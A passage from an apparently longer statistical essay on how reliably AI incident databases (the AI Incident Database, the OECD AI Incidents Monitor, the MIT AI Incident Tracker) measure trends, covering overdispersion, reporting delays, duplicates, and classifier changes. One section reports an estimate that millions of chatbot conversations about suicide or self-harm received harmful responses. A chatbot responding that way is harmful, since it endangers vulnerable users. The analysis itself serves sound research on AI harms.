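But suppose instead that the share of events that editors find varies at random from year to year, with a standard deviation of $c$ times its average. This adds $c^2(233^2+362^2)$ to the variance of the difference. The rise stops being significant when

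$$595+185{,}333\,c^2>\left(\frac{129}{1.96}\right)^2=4{,}332$$

which happens at $c\approx0.14$. Random changes of only 14% in how thoroughly editors cover a year would be enough. A few more volunteers or a change in someone's job could easily have an effect of that size, so the 5.3 standard errors are less impressive than they look.

There is no sign that growth has sped up. The security company RockCyber quotes the previous AI Index as reporting a 56.4% increase in 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The increase in 2025 was 55.4%, so the growth rate hardly changed. The yearly increase in the number of incidents grew from 84 to 129, but the difference of 45 has a standard error of $\sqrt{149+4\times233+362}=38$ even if incidents are independent.

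### From 109 to 148

The database's editor Daniel Atherton lists the new records every three months. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April has 109, and Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) has 148 for May to July. The periods have 89 and 92 days, so with a constant rate the later one should contain $92/181=50.8\%$ of the 257 records, or 130.6. The excess is

$$z=\frac{148-130.6}{\sqrt{257\times0.508\times0.492}}=\frac{17.4}{8.0}=2.2$$

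standard errors. That is just significant, but an overdispersion above $(2.17/1.96)^2\approx1.2$ removes the significance.

A single cluster produces more overdispersion than that. While looking into fake videos from an election in Kosovo, Atherton decided to work backwards through the local news for earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 records concern Kosovo. If those 15 form one cluster and the other 133 are independent, the overdispersion is about $(133+15^2)/148=2.4$.

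Leaving out those 15 records reduces the rise to 1.3 standard errors. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Atherton had also searched Balkan news sources in the earlier period, and 12 records from that period come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Leaving out both groups gives 97 records in the earlier period and 133 in the later one, a rise of 2.1 standard errors. So the regional searches don't explain the rise, but they show how much an editor's choices can change the total.

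The bigger problem is that these are counts of new records, many of which concern old events. Sorting the records by event date gives this breakdown:

| Records | Added February to April | Added May to July | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event in the same three months | 45 | 56 | +11 |
| Earlier event | 64 | 88 | +24 |
| No date listed | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Total | 109 | 148 | +39 |

Only 11 of the 39 additional records describe events from the current period, so most of the growth came from work on older cases. The same calculation for 45 and 56 gives a rise of 0.9 standard errors, which is no evidence of a change.

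### Can the series reveal its own overdispersion?

The estimate that Khismatullina and Vogt use for epidemic counts works for long daily series but not for these two yearly counts. Here it is $129^2/(2\times595)=14$, and nearly all of that could come from the rise itself.

The quarterly counts don't give a reliable estimate either. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 records added from August to October 2025, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 108 from November to January. The four counts are 101, 108, 109 and 148. The first three give an estimate of 0.08, which would mean that records arrive far more evenly than independent events. Adding the fourth raises the estimate to 1.7.

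The first three counts may be so similar because the editors' time limits how many records they can add. If so, the counts measure how much the editors can process, and a surge in real incidents could lengthen the queue without raising the count.

### How delay produces a fall

An analyst can avoid counting old events as new by using event dates, but then the most recent months are incomplete. Suppose that exactly 30 incidents happen every month. Editors add 40% of them in the same month, 30% in the next, 20% in the one after that and the last 10% a month later. At the end of June, the database contains:

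| Month | Incidents that happened | Share already added | Incidents in the database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| February | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| March | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| April | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| May | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| June | 30 | 40% | 12 |

Incidents seem to have dropped by 60% since March, from 30 to 12. That difference is 2.8 standard errors for Poisson counts, so a map could well mark a significant fall. The fall would disappear as editors caught up, and a new one would appear in the following months.

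If the delays are known, dividing each count by the share already added corrects the fall but increases the noise. The June estimate is $12/0.4=30$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{12}/0.4=8.7$, compared with 5.5 for a complete month.

The real records show the same pattern. These counts come from sorting the last three of Atherton's lists by event date:

| Date of event | Added Nov–Jan | Added Feb–Apr | Added May–Jul | Total by end of July 2026 |
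| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 62 | 28 | 17 | 107 |
| February to April 2026 | – | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| May to July 2026 | – | – | 56 | 56 |

Counted by event date, incidents fall from 107 to 73 to 56, and the drop from 107 to 56 is 4.0 standard errors. Counted by entry date, incidents in the same lists rise from 108 to 109 to 148. Neither count reliably measures how often incidents happened.

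To make the periods comparable, we can estimate how much a count grows as it ages. One quarter after the events, it has grown by a factor of

$$\frac{62+28+45+28}{62+45}=1.52$$

and over the following quarter by another $107/90=1.19$. Bringing all three periods to the same age gives 107, $73\times1.19=87$ and $56\times1.52\times1.19=101$. The significant fall is gone, and the differences that remain are within the noise.

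This correction assumes that editors keep finding old events at the same pace, which is doubtful. Five of the 17 late additions for November to January came from the Kosovo search, and nobody knows whether there will be a similar search next quarter. The corrected figures also aren't final, because editors are still adding events from all three periods.

### Past years keep growing

Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the yearly series, notes that the database still adds incidents from past years. Atherton's lists show that editors added 41 of the 2025 incidents between May and July 2026, after the AI Index had come out in April. Unless they removed or redated others, the 2025 total was at least 403 by the end of July.

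Published totals for the same year can therefore differ without anyone making a mistake. The news site TechRound reports that Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than the AI Index.

The AI Index comparison is probably fairer than it might seem, though. Its 2024 figure is 233 in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though the database's editors have kept adding incidents from 2024, including 21 between November 2025 and July 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures therefore each seem to date from soon after the end of the year they cover. A comparison using today's database would underestimate the increase, because incidents from 2024 have had a year longer to be added than those from 2025.

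Records for the early years were collected differently. According to the AI Incident Database, the people who built the original collection searched Google for known events and opened relevant links on the first three pages of results. This method favours events that were still easy to find years later. Part of the rise since 2012 may reflect only the change from searching for past events to following the news.

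The AI Incident Database has also added to its rules for accepting or rejecting reports. The October 2026 version of the guide clarifies that editors can record both a campaign, such as a wave of election deepfakes, and individual events within it. If editors do this more often than before, the count will go up.

### Which bandwidths the data allow

The yearly series has only 14 points, from 2012 to 2025. SiZer's usual minimum rules out bandwidths below 2 years in the middle of the series and below about 3.6 years at the end. A map could show that incidents have risen over the past decade, but it couldn't place the start of the rise within a year or two.

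Serial dependence would leave even less of the map coloured. If the errors were AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5, the 14 years would be equivalent to about 5.2 independent ones, and only the largest bandwidths would keep any colour. With a slightly higher coefficient, the whole map would be grey.

With monthly counts, the same limits would apply in months instead of years, but such small bandwidths have little power. For a Gaussian kernel, an expected count of $\lambda$ a month and a growth rate of $r$ a month, the slope divided by its standard error is about

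$$r\sqrt{\frac{4\sqrt\pi\,\lambda h^3}{D}}$$

With 30 incidents a month and growth of 55% a year, $r$ is 0.037, and the formula gives:

| Bandwidth in months | $D=1$ | $D=2.3$ | $D=7.3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 22 | 15 | 8.2 |

A row of the map typically needs a ratio of about 3. Monthly data would therefore add useful bandwidths from about 4 months if incidents are independent, or from a little over 6 months if the overdispersion is 7.3. They would also provide enough neighbouring counts to estimate the overdispersion properly. But if editors' effort drifts over many months, the large bandwidths are less reliable than the table suggests.

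In the early years, most windows would be nearly empty. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives fewer than 10 incidents for 2012, and the normal approximation is poor for such small numbers. It would be better to require that each window contain 5 incidents than that it contain 5 months. At five incidents a year, this requires a bandwidth of nearly 5 months.

Analyzing the series at scales shorter than a month would be of little use. Of the 144 dated incidents added from May to July 2026, 18 fall on the first day of a month, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Many of these 18 dates are probably placeholders, used when only the month or year was known.

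Whatever the bandwidth, the latest months need a correction for delay. The multiscale test for the temperature record also gives no sign for a trend in those months.

### More harm or better detection?

CloudTweaks writes that the rising curve is "not an artefact of expanded media attention" and reflects wider use of AI. That may be largely true, since many more people now use AI, but the counts alone don't show it. If $N$ incidents happen and a share $p$ of them reach the database, the expected count is $Np$. A 55% rise could mean 55% more incidents, or the same number of incidents with the recorded share rising from 10% to 15.5%, and no choice of bandwidth can distinguish between these cases.

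Forecasts from the database have the same limitation. A Poisson regression on the yearly totals, with a change of slope around 2021, projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. Five more years of 55% annual growth would give a factor of 9, so the forecast mostly extends the recent pace. Even an accurate forecast would predict only how many incidents are recorded, which also depends on how many records the editors can process.

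A real increase in incidents also would not necessarily mean that AI systems have become more dangerous to use. If use doubles and incidents rise by 55%, the rate per use falls by 22%. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

Editors could make the counts easier to interpret by running a fixed set of searches every month, in the same languages and sources, and marking the resulting records. A map of only those records would be much less sensitive to special projects such as the Kosovo search. It would still depend on how much journalists write about AI, which is a reason to also look at incidents as a share of news.

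## The OECD AI Incidents Monitor: counts and shares of news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. Its chart can show either the number of incidents and hazards or their share of all AI news. According to the OECD, the number has risen while the share has fallen. A significance map could therefore be blue (rising) for the number and red (falling) for the share.

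### From news article to incident

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds incidents and hazards in the news. The news platform Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into events. The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one checks the rest. An event is an incident if an AI system led to actual harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could.

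The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model then compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether they should be grouped.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so 37% of entries involve no actual harm. At least nine of the 18 newest entries on the OECD's live *AIM* site in early December 2026 were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction. For studying harm, it is better to map incidents alone, because a rise in warnings could otherwise look like a rise in harm.

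The methodology gives two different averages for the number of new incidents and hazards, 10 a day and 30 a day. The site's total rose from about 16,133 at the end of June, according to the OECD, to 19,565 in early December. That is 3,432 entries in 156 days, or 22 a day, though some may be older events that the OECD added later.

### Is the series long enough?

The series goes back at least to early 2020. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, which draws on a Statista chart, reports about 50 incidents a month in early 2020, over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. AI News reports 435 for January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The two sources may differ in whether they include hazards, so an analyst should download the whole series at once instead of piecing it together from published figures.

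From January 2020 to November 2026 there are 83 monthly counts. The usual minimum of 5 effective observations gives these smallest bandwidths:

| Errors | Middle of the series | Latest month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 2 months | 3.6 months |
| AR(1), $\phi=0.5$ | 6 months | 11 months |
| AR(1), $\phi=0.8$ | 17 months | 34 months |

With moderate dependence, an analyst could use bandwidths from 6 months to about 3 years, which is a wide enough range for a proper map. The counts are also large enough to detect a steep trend at short bandwidths. A tenfold rise in six years is 3.2% a month. If incidents are independent and there are 300 a month, that slope is 4.2 standard errors from zero at a bandwidth of 2 months. With an overdispersion of 10, it would reach 3 standard errors at a bandwidth of 3.5 months.

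Random noise is therefore not the main difficulty here. What matters more is whether the monitor measured the same thing throughout.

### Two correct maps with opposite colours

According to the site, incidents "seem to be getting more media attention lately" but have fallen as a share of AI news. The statement includes no percentage or starting date and has not changed since at least June. At 22 entries among about 1,000 AI events a day, the share would be roughly 2%. Using the two averages in the methodology, it would be 1% or 3%. These estimates are too rough to show a trend.

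An invented example shows how both statements can be true:

| | First month | Two years later | Change in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI news events | 10,000 | 30,000 | |
| Incidents | 300 | 600 | +10 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 3% | 2% | −5.3 |

The standard error of the change in the count is $\sqrt{300+600}=30$. For the share it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.97}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.02\times0.98}{30{,}000}}=0.0019$$

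or 0.19 percentage points. If the changes were steady, a map of the count would be blue at large bandwidths and a map of the share would be red. Neither would be a false positive.

On a logarithmic scale, the connection is exact. The logarithm of the share is the logarithm of the count minus the logarithm of all AI news. A local slope is a weighted sum of the observations, so at every date and bandwidth

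$$\text{slope of log share}=\text{slope of log count}-\text{slope of log AI news}$$

In the example, the yearly slopes are 0.35 for the count and 0.55 for AI news, so the slope for the share is −0.20. The share map is red where AI news grows significantly faster than incidents. Printing a third map, for AI news itself, next to the other two would help.

### Why neither measure gives harm per use

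The count is the number of stories about AI harm that the monitor found, which is useful to a regulator who has to follow them up. The share is the proportion of AI news that these stories make up, so it falls if newspapers print more about chip stocks and product launches.

As with the AI Incident Database, calculating a safety rate would require dividing harm by use. In the example above, incidents per use halved if use quadrupled, but rose by a third if use grew by 50%. The maps would look the same in both cases.

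Mengesha and colleagues attempt this kind of estimate for US conversations in which people ask chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combine data on chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how common such conversations are and how often its models respond badly. They estimate that the number of these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated number with a harmful response rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%.

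These figures are rough. OpenAI measured bad responses in deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. If the harm estimate could be off by up to a factor of two and the exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5, the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell is only 59%. Still, this is an estimate of the quantity people usually care about, and the monitor alone could not have provided it.

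### One story, many entries

The same study shows how badly repeated coverage can distort a count. The researchers searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

If the entries were independent, the rise from 8 to 77 would be 7.5 times its standard error. The rise from one case to three is no evidence of a change, because if four cases fell at random into two equally likely years, at least three would land in the second year 31% of the time.

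Duplicates arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a new event, although the comparison with similar entries catches some of them. The short window also means that recent months are nearly complete and need little correction for reporting delay. However, the monitor dates events by their news coverage, which can come after the harm. For example, an entry from 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's use of pirated books, which had already led to a $1.5 billion settlement in 2025.

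A death may produce news when it happens, again when the family sues, and again when the case settles. The errors are then correlated at gaps of months or years, with little correlation at shorter gaps. An AR(1) model doesn't capture this pattern. Grouping entries by case before drawing the map would remove most of this dependence, though someone would have to check the groups.

General articles are harder to deal with because they aren't about a single case. For example, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) summarises a year of deepfakes but counts as one entry on 26 December.

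Topics also come in bursts. Of the 18 newest entries in early December, seven were about cyberattacks or weaknesses in encryption, including warnings from Swiss and Danish financial authorities. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of coverage rise and fall intermittently. If bursts last from days to years, the errors may resemble the long-memory noise that produced many false colours in simulations.

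Using shares of AI news instead of counts doesn't necessarily help, because a burst of news can also affect the denominator. If a big product launch doubles AI news for a month, that month's share halves even if the number of incidents stays the same.

### When the detector changes

Suppose that $I$ incidents appear in the world's news, along with $A$ AI-related events in total. The news collection captures a fraction $c$ of both, and the classifier recognises a fraction $d$ of the incidents it receives. Ignoring false alarms,

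$$\text{count}=c\,d\,I, \qquad \text{share}=\frac{c\,d\,I}{c\,A}=\frac{d\,I}{A}$$

The share is therefore unaffected by a larger news collection if the new outlets have the same mix of stories as the old ones, which is an advantage over the count. The size of the collection is also uncertain. At the monitor's launch, the OECD described the collection as over a million stories a day from 150,000 sources, while the methodology gives 150,000 articles a day.

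A better classifier, however, raises both the count and the share. The OECD replaced its classifier in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the old one, which looked for sentences that linked two names, such as a carmaker and its driving software, to an AI incident. The old classifier also used a broader definition of AI that included simple statistical credit scoring. The OECD is now reclassifying the older events with the new one, which should eventually make the series consistent. Until then, any change around November 2024 may be due to the new classifier.

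How large would a step have to be to matter? With a Gaussian kernel, a sudden jump of $s$ in the monthly count produces a maximum slope of $0.40\,s/h$. Dividing this by the standard error of the slope for independent errors gives about

$$1.06\,\frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt h$$

For 300 incidents a month and a 20% jump, $s$ is 60 and $\sigma$ is about 17, so at a bandwidth of 6 months the slope is 9 standard errors from zero. Even with an overdispersion of 7.3, the value that would have cancelled the yearly rise in the AI Incident Database, the slope is still 3.3 standard errors from zero. Increasing the bandwidth makes the jump more significant until the window is longer than the series. The blue patch would also extend for months on either side of the jump and could easily be mistaken for a gradual rise.

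An analyst can add a step to each local fit at the known date of the classifier change, so that the slope comes only from changes before and after it. This makes the standard error about 1.9 times as large at that date. Running both classifiers on the same few months of news would be better, because the ratio of their counts would give the size of the step.

That requires knowing when the classifier changed. The published method has three categories: incident, hazard and unrelated. But the explanations for the December 2026 entries also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has apparently changed its models' instructions since it wrote the description of the method, which doesn't include the date of the change.

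Even a classifier that never changes can produce misleading trends. Suppose that there are always 20 real incidents a day, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of other AI events:

| AI events a day | Real incidents found | False alarms | Total flagged | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18 | 10 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 3,000 | 18 | 30 | 48 | 1.6% |

The count rises by about 70% and the share falls by over 40%, although the number of incidents has not changed. The OECD reports a precision of 89% for the old classifier, which means it was right about 89% of the sentences it flagged in a test. Incidents are much rarer in daily news than in the test, so this figure doesn't give the false alarm rate there. Checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged events every month would measure that rate.

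### Five years of shares by type of harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* instead shows the share of incidents in each category, using a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. It reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025. The share due to AI systems' lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period.

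Five yearly values are too few for a significance map. A Gaussian kernel gives less than full weight to every year except the central one, so the effective sample size stays below 5 at any finite bandwidth, and the whole map would be grey.

A run of rises is some evidence by itself, since five values in random order would rise every time only once in 120. But the tracker has many categories. Among 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one would rise or fall every year by luck is

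$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{120}\right)^{20}\approx29\%$$

Small categories are also noisy. The tracker puts 4% of 2025 incidents in the "unacceptable" risk class of the EU's AI Act, a share that has risen every year since 2022. If the total is close to the 362 incidents in the AI Index, that is about 14 incidents, and the share has a standard error of one percentage point. The starting year is also unusual because the AI Incident Database received fewer reports in 2022, which it attributes to limited data collection.

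The shares of a complete set of categories add up to 100%, so one can't rise unless another falls. If one year has 60 capability failures and 40 scams, and the next has 60 capability failures and 140 scams, capability failures drop from 60% to 30% of the total even though their number stays the same. In the actual data, incidents involving tools that generate images, video or voices have grown to about half of the total since 2022, which would push down the share of most other kinds.

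Even with no trend at all, random variation makes shares move in opposite directions. If incidents fall independently into categories with expected shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the correlation between the two observed shares in a year is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p_1p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}$$

For expected shares of 50% and 20%, this correlation is −0.5. A rise in one category and a fall in another are therefore not separate findings.

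An analyst with monthly data could avoid part of this problem by mapping the logarithm of the ratio between two categories, such as scams to capability failures. Growth in a third category would leave that ratio unchanged. The map would show which of the two is growing faster, but the analyst would need the separate counts to tell whether either is falling.
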